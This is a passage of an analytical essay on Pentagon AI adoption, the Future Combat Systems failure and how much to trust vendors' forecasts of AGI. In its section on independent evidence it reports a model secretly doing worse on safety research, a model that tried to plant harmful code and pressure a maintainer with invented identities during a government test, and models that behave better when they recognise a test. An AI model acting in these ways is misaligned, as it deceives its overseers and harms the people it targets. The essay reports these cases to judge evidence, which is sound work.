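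Scholars close to the Pentagon have argued instead that who gets the most advanced AI first may matter less than who uses AI most widely. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who had both worked in the department, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that the pursuit of AGI was distracting the United States from putting existing AI to use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also hold that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a technology. Many historical cases support this view, including the use of tanks in 1940. But the argument assumes that the side in second place has time to catch up. If AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, a short lead could grow much longer.

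### Buying the AI that exists

The Pentagon's leaders have been eager customers for current AI, whatever they think of AGI. In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to help choose targets. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. Kane and Chaudhry write that the system produced and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

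Cameron Stanley, who took over Martell's old job, told a House subcommittee in May that the campaign had settled the matter. He wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that the question is "not whether it works" but how to extend it to over three million users. He credits Maven and a related data system with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds", and a page later with cutting the time to synchronize targeting from weeks to hours. He does not define either interval or report how many of the strikes hit the right target. The figures are strong evidence that the military uses these systems but weaker evidence that they succeed, because a force can find targets much faster without choosing them any better.

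The Pentagon used Claude despite a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Contract talks had broken down early in the year over the company's limits on autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. On May 1 the department raised the number of AI suppliers it had cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. It could have used the dispute as a reason to slow down, so its decision to add suppliers suggests that it did not doubt the technology.

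Office work has changed even faster. GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025 and had 1.2 million users by May. In September a senior research official said the total had reached 1.7 million of the department's three million people, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. About 500,000 users, or one in six of the department's people, seemed to use it nearly every day. Only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure the same week. The two figures cannot measure the same thing, since a site cannot have more users in one week than in total.

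Officials' public language matches their spending. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead." In its January 2026 strategy, the department ranked the risks of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. Graham reports that the Pentagon's AI chief dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". The one fear Stanley admitted to in September was that the department and industry would run short of computing power as AI went "into everything".

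The department has been slower with less visible work. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and did not say how the projects were going. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute and has a reason to stress such gaps, but a missed deadline and seven unfilled positions are hard to dismiss as opinion.

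### Planning for AI that doesn't exist yet

Officials don't need to believe in AGI to justify any of this spending. A model that drafts memos or sorts drone video is worth buying even if AI stops improving. Stanley's seven-page statement on AI never mentions AGI. Evidence that the Pentagon was planning for AGI would include staff assigned to that work, a budget for it, or a weapon whose requirements depend on when AGI arrives.

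The clearest example is the AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress had to order. Senator Mike Rounds's original bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), dropped AGI from the name but kept it in the duties. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are to lead the committee, with the second-ranking officers of the services as members. The committee must write a policy for adopting and governing AGI, forecast which technologies could lead to it, study how enemies might pursue it, and examine whether commanders could override such a system.

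This is a serious list, and the members are senior enough to act on it. But the law gives the committee no staff or money of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Its report is due on January 31, 2027, so it might meet three or four times before then. The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it and any planning may be secret.

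In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth to request a briefing on the committee within 60 days. According to *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked in the letter whether AI could become capable enough at AI research to improve very rapidly, whether this could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would know if China were close. The answers would decide whether Horowitz and Kahn are right to care more about wide use than about arriving first.

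One large Pentagon project might count as preparation for AGI. Stanley's statement describes planned computing centers of more than 100 megawatts that could train the largest models on secret data. The centers would be useful if AGI arrived, but the department also needs the computing power for the models it already runs.

Visible planning therefore lags well behind the survey's forecasts. If the median respondent is right, AGI will arrive in 2032, about six years before a typical major program that starts in 2026 delivers anything. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, so waiting for them would be risky.

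### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the Navy was one of the first services to make the change mandatory. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil.

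The order marks no technical milestone and does not change existing regulations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, though a reader without the background might take these names to mean that the military believed it had built something smarter than people. The office's programs continued as before. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. An official who now writes "super intelligence" may mean software that schedules truck repairs, so the term is almost useless as evidence of what that official expects. It will also make it harder to tell from official documents who is planning for AI that is smarter than people.

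The Super Intelligence Force has a similar problem. Its purpose is to coordinate AI policy across the government, and nothing in Trump's announcement gives it the job of preparing the military for AGI. Trump announced it on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. It is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

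### Whether anyone cites Future Combat Systems

It is very hard to find officials who publicly cite FCS or network-centric warfare as a reason to doubt AGI, and none do so in the statements above. General Hyten came fairly close when he blamed the failed wargame of 2020 on an old faith in information dominance, but he was discussing a plan for fighting a war, not AGI.

When people in this debate do cite history, they tend to use it to argue for going faster. Stanley's statement criticizes traditional programs that kept soldiers "at arm's length" and delivered equipment that was obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. That could describe parts of FCS, but Stanley instead cites Project Maven, which began in 2017 and put engineers next to the analysts who would use their software. Shanahan and Reiner invoke Andrew Marshall, whose office brought the revolution in military affairs into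 Pentagon thinking. They present Marshall as a model of foresight and urge the military to reorganize around AI, but they don't mention the Army's failed attempt to reorganize around networks.

One survey respondent did touch on the memory of failed programs, saying that the military's "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure." But the respondent was criticizing a culture that was holding AI back.

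Officials may be keeping their doubts private because their leaders want speed. That would explain the silence in congressional testimony better than the silence in the survey, where respondents were anonymous. The institute published only a selection of their comments, so an unpublished one may mention FCS. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon cancelled FCS 17 years ago and many people who now work on AI policy had nothing to do with it.

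## 2002–2026: How far to trust what sellers claim

The people who know most about a new technology are usually selling it. Officials still face this problem, as the people who ran FCS did. The Army responded by paying the seller to help run the program. In May 2003 it made Boeing the lead systems integrator (LSI) for full development, and Boeing brought in SAIC as a subcontractor to share the role.

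The Army did not think it could manage FCS alone. It wanted to finish development in about five and a half years, less time than it usually takes to develop a single weapon. GAO reported in 2007 that software would control an estimated 95 percent of FCS's performance, while the Army's engineers knew more about armored vehicles than about software. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian workforce by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002. According to RAND, the Army estimated that staffing a program office would take one to two years, and the first milestone was only 16 months away.

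Army leaders also believed that defense contractors had less reason to do their best work in development because they traditionally made most of their profit from production. The Army therefore offered good pay for development and did not promise the LSI a role in production. By 2007, however, it was planning to hire Boeing for early production as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010), a GAO official told Congress in 2008 that the Army had given up "a key point of leverage".

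The arrangement left the Army poorly placed to check Boeing's work. On the team developing the network, the LSI had 28 representatives for every one from the Army, and some of the Army's representatives were contractors. On the vehicle team, where the Army knew more, the ratio was about 15 to one. Boeing was also writing the software that every FCS system would run on. In March 2007, almost four years into development, a Pentagon official was still calling the strategy "experimental", according to Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007).

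### What the Army paid for

The main development contract was worth $17.5 billion, with $15.2 billion for costs and up to $2.3 billion for the LSI's fee, or profit. The Army had to reimburse the costs whether or not the equipment worked, as long as the LSI made its best effort. This is normal for development contracts, since few companies would promise to invent something at a fixed price. The fee could have rewarded success, but the Army paid half of it in fixed annual installments and tied the other half mostly to activity.

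Half of this incentive fee was for "performance", which usually meant completing a review or a set of documents. For one payment of about $100 million, the LSI had to update an analysis of how effective the force would be, but the criteria did not specify a required result. Earlier, while the Army and Boeing were still negotiating the terms of full development, a third of the available incentive fee was for completing the agreement.

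A quarter of the incentive fee was for controlling costs. Boeing earned part of this if its own estimate of the cost of a brigade's equipment kept falling along an agreed path, and faced no penalty if the estimate later proved wrong. RAND pointed out that people working in good faith could always meet such a target by making optimistic assumptions. The last quarter was for staying on schedule, but the program kept rewriting the schedule.

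The fee schedule also favored the LSI, which could earn $1.9 billion of the $2.3 billion in fees by the critical design review in 2011, before anyone had tested the prototypes together. GAO had found that development costs in 26 earlier programs grew by about 28 percent, with almost 20 percentage points of that growth coming after the critical design review. The Army scheduled most of the fees early because it wanted fast progress at the start, which was a reasonable aim, but this left only about $350 million for the years when problems usually appear.

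Even a tougher official would have struggled to withhold Boeing's fee. The Army wrote the requirements, approved the subcontractors and depended on radio programs that Boeing did not control, so Boeing could nearly always point to a government decision behind a failure. The vehicles grew too heavy, for example, partly because a lightweight armor the Army was developing fell short. When the Army enlarged the program in 2004, it accepted responsibility for the higher cost and later paid the full incentive fee. RAND found that Boeing earned all the fees available to it before the 2009 restructuring.

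None of this shows that Boeing deceived anyone. RAND concluded that the LSI had generally met expectations and credited the arrangement with letting the Army promote competition among subcontractors. But Boeing could do what the contract required without the Army getting a working brigade, so officials who saw full payment at every stage learned almost nothing about whether the network would work.

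### Who checked the work

The Army brought in outside reviewers, but program officials told RAND that these teams too often lacked expertise or the standing to influence decisions, and that many members had worked on FCS or had other ties to it. The lead systems integrator also shared leadership of the organization that tested prototypes, and some Army testers worried that they could not be independent while working so closely with the integrator.

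The Pentagon's cost analysts were more independent, but their superiors did not have to accept their estimates. The analysts' estimates for FCS were well above the Army's, yet the Pentagon let the Army keep using its own figures in budget requests.

In 2009 Gates complained that the FCS fee structure gave the government little leverage over costs, and the order that ended the program told the Army to stop relying on a lead systems integrator. The Army could not do so at once. According to GAO, it still planned to buy the first three brigade sets of leftover FCS equipment through the same contractor.

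Congress had already begun to restrict such arrangements. Critics feared that an integrator would write requirements to suit its own products, hire its own subsidiaries or certify its own work. They had similar complaints about the Coast Guard's Deepwater program, which Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman managed. The main restriction, in U.S. Code's *Contracts*, bars an LSI on a major system from having a direct financial interest in building any part of it. A provision in the fiscal 2008 defense act, reproduced in Wifcon's *Sec. 802. Lead Systems Integrators*, went further by barring the Pentagon, from October 2010, from giving a new LSI contract for a major system to any company that was not already doing that job.

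The ban on financial interests was still in force in May 2026, according to DFARS's *209.570-2 Policy*, though the defense secretary can make exceptions by certifying certain facts to Congress. These rules address a real conflict of interest, but they apply only to companies that manage a whole program, not to a company that sells its own AI model to the Pentagon and describes how good the model is.

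### How much to discount a seller's claim

Officials can't ignore sellers, who often know things nobody else does, but they can ask how likely a seller would be to make the same claim if it were false.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, officials consider 1,000 possible claims about new technologies, 200 of which are true. Sellers would make 95 percent of the true claims and 80 percent of the false ones, since they are optimistic and want the sale. An independent test then passes 90 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones.

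| Stage | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The seller makes the claim | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| It then passes an independent test | 171 | 64 | 73% |
| It instead passes a test the seller helped design | 171 | 384 | 31% |

The seller's word raises the chance that the claim is true only from 20 to 23 percent, because officials would have heard nearly the same thing if it were false. The test is much more informative because false claims usually fail it. Evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. This ratio is about 1.2 for the seller's word and 9 for the test.

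The last row assumes that the seller influences the test enough for 60 percent of false claims to pass. The ratio drops to 1.5, so the buyer learns little more from a pass than from the sales pitch. The Army had this problem when the LSI helped run its tests.

A seller's silence can be more informative than a claim. In this example, sellers stay quiet about 10 true claims and 160 false ones, so a claim they don't make has only a 6 percent chance of being true. If most vendors say their software works when the enemy is jamming it and one avoids the subject, a buyer should find out why.

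Five vendors making the same claim are closer to one independent source than to five if they have all read the same market forecast and want the same contract.

### What AI companies have to gain

The companies that build the most capable AI models have reasons to sound optimistic. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Investors will pay more for shares like these if they expect AI to do much of the world's work. The companies also compete for government contracts.

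A company can play down the dangers of AI to avoid regulation, or play them up if it thinks new rules would hurt smaller competitors more. A cynic can therefore find a selfish motive for almost anything a company says. Finding one doesn't help anyone decide whether the statement is true, so it makes sense to look at each claim separately.

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 share filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions the month before. The figure deserves more trust in a filing than in an advertisement because investors can sue over false statements in a filing. In the calculation, this lowers the probability that the company would make the claim if it were false. But the figure measures the amount of code, so it doesn't show that Claude did 90 percent of the engineers' work.

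Defense vendors make vaguer claims. Shield AI, which makes software for flying aircraft, has said it is building the world's best AI pilot. "Best" could refer to dogfighting, navigation without GPS or something else. There is some outside evidence on dogfighting. In August 2020, software from Heron Systems, a company Shield AI later bought, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a contest organized by DARPA. The fights took place in a simulator, and the software was given its opponent's exact position. The result was strong evidence that software could outfly a person under those conditions, but only weak evidence of how it would perform with real sensors against an enemy trying to hide.

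### How company leaders' forecasts turned out

Some past forecasts had dates, so readers can check them. The table includes well-known ones from Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by the deadline |
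| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025 |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human probably in 2025, or within two years | Missed as a claim about every field, though AI solved famous mathematical problems a few months after the deadline |
| Amodei, October 2024: AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026 | Met in parts of mathematics; by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August |
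| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Too early for the software industry as a whole; Amodei said that October that it had come true inside Anthropic |
| Altman, October 2025: AI able to work as a research intern by September 2026 | Probably exceeded in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem that month |

Six famous forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate from, and people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. Some are also hard to score. In 2024, Amodei said only that such AI "could" come by 2026, so almost nothing could have proved him wrong.

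Still, the worst misses were about robotaxis. Musk's 2019 forecast was the civilian equivalent of a fielding claim, because Tesla had to make its software safe enough for real streets, satisfy regulators and operate a fleet. Forecasts of what models could do on a computer were much closer, and the most recent one may have been too cautious. An official might take a company's dates for new capabilities fairly seriously, but add years to its dates for anything that depends on vehicles, radios or approvals.

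Another useful check is whether a forecast date keeps moving, as the date for the first FCS brigade did. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has centered his forecasts for human-level AI on about 2028 since at least 2011. In November 2026 he gave a 65 percent chance that a minimal form of AGI would arrive before then. Legg hasn't postponed the date as it approached, though that doesn't make his forecast right.

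### Warnings from inside the companies

People usually have less reason to invent a claim that would hurt them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported both statements in its newsletter. Anthropic was about two months from selling its shares, a time when few companies would want their staff to say that their industry might cause human extinction.

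Skeptics reply that alarm is also advertising, because a product dangerous enough to end the world must be very powerful. The argument has some force. OpenAI gained enormous publicity in February 2019 by withholding the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The advertising theory explains a company's announcements better than it explains the warnings of a researcher who resigns. Giving up a well-paid job to speak is good evidence that the person believes the warning. It is weaker evidence that the warning is correct, because sincere people can be wrong and researchers who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

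Admissions that make a product look both worse and less useful are easier to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing poorer work on some safety research without telling anyone. On comparable coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16 percent when they were described as making AI more capable. OpenAI had little apparent reason to invent this. A military customer should take it seriously, because a model that quietly does worse on work it objects to could do the same with a targeting plan.

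### Evidence that does not rest on the seller's word

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. Programs such as Lean check a proof one logical step at a time and reject it if any step doesn't follow. Once a proof passes, it doesn't matter who wrote it or what they were selling. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the company claims to have proved, but they can do this without trusting the company.

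In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The refutation came with a Lean proof. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic, which would have gained from finding a mistake in a competitor's work, posted its own refutation of the hypothesis. If a check like this passed only one false claim in 10,000, it would raise the 23 percent in the earlier example to more than 99.9 percent.

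A correct proof still doesn't show how often a model succeeds. That same month OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That rate is extraordinary for research mathematics, where a wrong attempt does little harm. A commander could not use a system that succeeded 9 percent of the time unless someone could recognize the failures before acting on them.

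The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models but does not sell them. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had deliberately turned off some safeguards and left the model connected to the internet, and it reported no resulting harm. The test is evidence that the model could carry out a deceptive attack and that its developer had not made it behave reliably.

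When the institute repeated the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so a buyer learns little by asking a model how it would behave. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more unsafe models will pass, and a good result becomes weaker evidence of safety even if the tester is completely independent.

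Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, did this on 59 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 and 4 percent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. These rates exclude questions answered correctly, so a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59 percent gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 12.

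Those 18 wrong answers may matter more to an intelligence analyst than a few extra correct ones. The same firm ranked OpenAI's model second in its overall ability index, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking would miss a serious weakness. The results are also evidence against a general belief that all language models invent facts at about the same rate.

### Selling a product and selling a forecast

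In 2003 the Army could not try out the FCS brigade Boeing was selling, because it did not exist. An official can test an AI company's model right away. If the model translates intercepted messages badly, the Pentagon can switch to another supplier's, whereas replacing Boeing would have meant rebuilding the management of the whole program.

AI companies also promote predictions about models they have not built, and a good product can make these predictions more persuasive than they should be. Building a model and describing it accurately does not show that a company knows when AGI will arrive, although a good forecasting record would be some evidence.

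Boeing put $86 million of its own money into the technology phase before full development, but RAND notes that the government reimburses much of this kind of research spending. AI companies and their investors are risking far more of their own money on data centers, which suggests that they believe their forecasts. But investors have sincerely believed in many technologies that failed. The spending also becomes weaker evidence as founders and early investors sell shares to the public, because the buyers take on part of the risk.

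### The government's ability to check

The Pentagon is not well prepared to test all these claims, given the cuts to its independent test office and the unfilled positions in its responsible AI office. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. Secrecy can protect sensitive findings, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

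Officials have cheaper ways to check sellers' claims than they had with FCS. A small office can write a few hundred problems from its own work, keep them secret from vendors and run every new model on them. It can also use results from other organizations, such as the British institute, and pay suppliers for passing the buyer's tests instead of for completing reviews. The Pentagon moved toward this kind of payment after FCS, telling the services in 2009 to make sure fees reflected demonstrated performance.

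Forecasts are harder to judge because testing a current model can't settle them. Officials can still record each company's prediction, with its date and definition, and compare it with what happens. Someone who had done this since 2016 would now trust Musk's delivery dates less than Altman's research goals.

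## How much the Future Combat Systems failure says about AGI

Hardly any serving official has publicly cited FCS as a reason for caution about AI, but Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, did so in *The Case for Caution* (2025), which lists FCS among several failed revolutions. The article argues that the military should use AI for intelligence analysis, supply and office work but should not yet reorganize its forces around it. It is about AI in general, not AGI, but anyone who accepts the argument for today's models will probably also apply it to AGI, which doesn't exist yet.

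### How people remember a failure

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968), a study of how governments misread one another, suggests that an event shapes a person's later judgment more if it was recent, mattered greatly to their country, and involved them directly. The influence is even stronger on someone whose unpopular warning proved right. Anthony Eden left the British government over his views before the Second World War, and events vindicated him. This probably made him quicker to see Egypt's President Nasser as another Hitler. An engineer who warned in 2003 that the FCS vehicles were too heavy has similar reasons to see any ambitious program as another FCS.

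Being right once doesn't prove a person judges evidence well. Jervis thought Churchill fitted each German move into his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did, but that Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct.

A remembered failure can also push people too far the other way. As Jervis put it, "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." Many British and French leaders believed that misunderstandings had caused the First World War, so they were patient with Hitler. Later leaders were determined not to repeat that mistake. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) lists five crises, from Korea to the Persian Gulf, in which leaders invoked the lesson of Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The lesson is unlikely to have fitted all five equally well.

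*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) uses interviews and declassified documents to argue that analogies with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu helped US officials reach their decisions on Vietnam in 1965, and didn't just help them defend decisions they had already made. Khong also found that policymakers often use analogies poorly. One reason, which Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, takes from Khong's book, is that they choose past cases that only superficially resemble the present one. FCS and military AI have many superficial similarities, since people have promoted both with talk of robots, shared data and faster decisions. These similarities would bring FCS to mind even if the reasons it failed had nothing to do with AI.

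### Listing likenesses and differences

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes a simple defense against bad analogies proposed by the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. Officials first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers an analogy, they list how the two situations are alike and how they differ. May advised further discussion if they could not find at least three similarities and three differences. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy's advisers took seriously a comparison between a surprise US air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, but dropped less useful comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

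The same exercise for FCS and AGI might look like this.

| | FCS in 2003 | AGI in late 2026 | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | See, decide and act before the enemy | Often the same | Yes |
| Finished system to test | None | None | Yes |
| Sellers' interests | Boeing earned fees during development | Companies want investors and contracts | Yes |
| Fitting it into the force | Depended on unfinished radio programs | Would depend on military data, networks and rules | Yes |
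| Source of money | The Army | Mostly private investors | No |
| Earlier versions in use | Almost none | Current models, with over a million Pentagon users | No |
| Outside tests | Few, and mostly late | Frequent, though only of current models | No |
| If the Pentagon withdraws | The program ends | Companies and other countries continue | No |

FCS is much better evidence about getting AGI into military units than about whether anyone will build it. Most of the similarities between the two cases concern military adoption, while most of the differences concern whether the technology will be built at all.

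### How far one failure should move a belief

Jervis wrote that Hitler's career did not change the probability that some later state was an aggressor. That is true of the probability itself. People who don't know the probability can still learn something about it from each new case, but it is hard to decide how much.

One way to work this out is to treat an official's belief as if it came from s past successes and f past failures, which makes the estimated chance that the next program will succeed s/(s + f). An unsure official might start with two successes and two failures, or 50 percent. One more failure lowers the estimate to two in five, or 40 percent. If the official instead studies ten more programs and finds two successes and eight failures, the estimate falls to four in 14, or about 29 percent.

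An official with more experience should change their estimate less. Someone who has seen 20 successes and 20 failures should go from 50 percent to about 49 percent after one more failure. A failure that only partly resembles the new case should also count for less. If FCS counts as half a failure, the unsure official's estimate falls to 44 percent.

Somebody whose estimate drops from 50 percent to 14 percent because of FCS is treating it as ten failures. Personal memory of the program can easily have this effect. The program's great expense is a reason to worry about the cost of failure, but not a reason to think failure is more frequent. The radios, the vehicles and the cancelled spin-outs shared many of the same plans and assumptions, so the official should not count them as fully separate failures.

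### Which cases to count

Anyone who wants to draw on more cases than FCS has to decide which ones belong together. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of doing this while working on a new school curriculum in Israel. The team members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked one of them, an expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

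The expert had known these facts but had not used them in the first estimate. Kahneman called an estimate based on a project's own details the inside view, and one based on similar projects the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a method. A forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, works out how their results varied, and places the new project within that range. The group has to be large enough for useful statistics, and its projects have to be similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison.

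*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) defines "uniqueness bias" as the tendency to see one's own project as more unusual than it is. An AI company may show this bias if it replies that nothing like AGI has ever existed. Nobody had landed people on the Moon before Apollo, but NASA's leaders refused to treat the program as exceptional. When engineers estimated its cost at $10 billion, the leaders objected that this assumed everything would work. The engineers raised the estimate to $13 billion, the leaders raised it to $20 billion, and Apollo stayed within that budget.

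But NASA believed that the basic knowledge for Apollo already existed, and nobody can be sure of that for AGI. Flyvbjerg also acknowledged in 2006 that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that choosing a comparison is harder for unfamiliar technologies. At least three reference classes are plausible for AGI, and they lead to different conclusions.

| Class | What its record suggests | Main weakness |
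|---|---|---|
| Army programs after Milestone B | About three in four avoid cancellation, though most run late | The Army isn't developing AGI |
| Promised military revolutions | Many disappoint, but a few, such as stealth and precision weapons, succeed | Nobody has an agreed list |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | They change war and most other activities, often over decades | They join the list only after they succeed |

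The last weakness is serious because a fair list of general-purpose technologies would also include those that people wrongly expected to change everything. In the 1950s, for example, some engineers hoped that atomic power would drive aircraft and cars. Adding such cases would lower the success rate, but nobody knows by how much.

Officials can choose a reference class to suit the claim they are judging. Army programs are the best guide to whether a brigade will receive an AI system on time. Earlier military revolutions are more useful for judging whether such a system would win wars, and general-purpose technologies are more useful for judging how much AI might eventually matter.

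None of the three gives a date for AGI. The accuracy of earlier technology forecasts is more relevant to its timing. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found that 1990s predictions about military technology in 2020 had "respectably high" accuracy. This is only a mild reason to take capability forecasts seriously, because AGI is less familiar than most military technologies.

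### The case for wariness

FCS was part of a longer pattern, and Lin describes several other examples in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*. In 1961 the Army's research director testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, an early missile defense. Five years later, the Army secretary said engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor. The only site the United States eventually opened, in 1975, closed within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it could stop a large attack. The Navy later spent about $500 million over 15 years on a gun that fired projectiles with electricity, then cancelled it in 2021. The gun's barrels wore out quickly, and ships had too little power for it.

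Lin chose these cases to illustrate excessive optimism, so they can't show how often military technologies fail. They are more useful as evidence that the same pressures recur. Managers have to protect their programs from others competing for the same money, and military culture rewards people who say a job can be done. RAND found that FCS managers thought they had to keep a "positive attitude" to motivate their staff.

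Not all of this optimism is honest. Kahneman originally blamed bad forecasts mainly on honest optimism, while Flyvbjerg blamed deliberate misstatement by people who wanted their projects approved. After long discussions, they agreed that both matter and that deception matters more as money and political pressure increase. An honest optimist may change a forecast after seeing the record of similar projects, but someone who misstated it deliberately is more likely to say that the record doesn't apply.

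#### The Pentomic divisions

In the 1950s the Army reorganized its divisions because it believed tactical nuclear weapons would dominate the next war. According to Plummer, it replaced the regiments with five smaller "battle groups", which could spread out so that one nuclear explosion would not destroy them all. The Army also rebuilt its supply system and chains of command. But political leaders were unwilling to use the weapons. The battle groups were too small for long conventional fights, and their scattered command posts had trouble directing them. By Plummer's account, the episode took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had.

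The Army's reorganization around nuclear weapons is in some ways a better warning about AGI than FCS is. Nuclear weapons worked, unlike the FCS network, but the Army wrongly predicted how governments would use them. AGI could likewise arrive on schedule and still disappoint a military that had reorganized around one guess about its use.

Plummer concludes from such cases that the Pentagon usually overcorrects when it builds its forces around a new technology. The cases better support "sometimes", because the article doesn't count the successes. Armored divisions with radios, for example, succeeded after looking like a gamble in the 1930s.

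#### Integration and organization

Inventing a technology may also be easier than fitting it into an army. Lin describes a test of image-recognition software trained to find missiles using pictures of a single missile taken at an angle. When it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, yet reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. In another test, a system trained to recognize human movement failed to detect a squad of marines who hid under cardboard boxes, carried a small tree and turned somersaults.

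Both systems were narrow, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the general-purpose models of late 2026. The marines' behavior is more relevant, because enemies will try to fool newer models too. A company can release a new version after customers complain, but a failure in combat may kill soldiers before they can report it.

Organizations can cause further delays. Plummer complains that the Pentagon still has computer systems from the 1970s and separate service networks that can't safely run advanced models.

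#### Doubts about AGI itself

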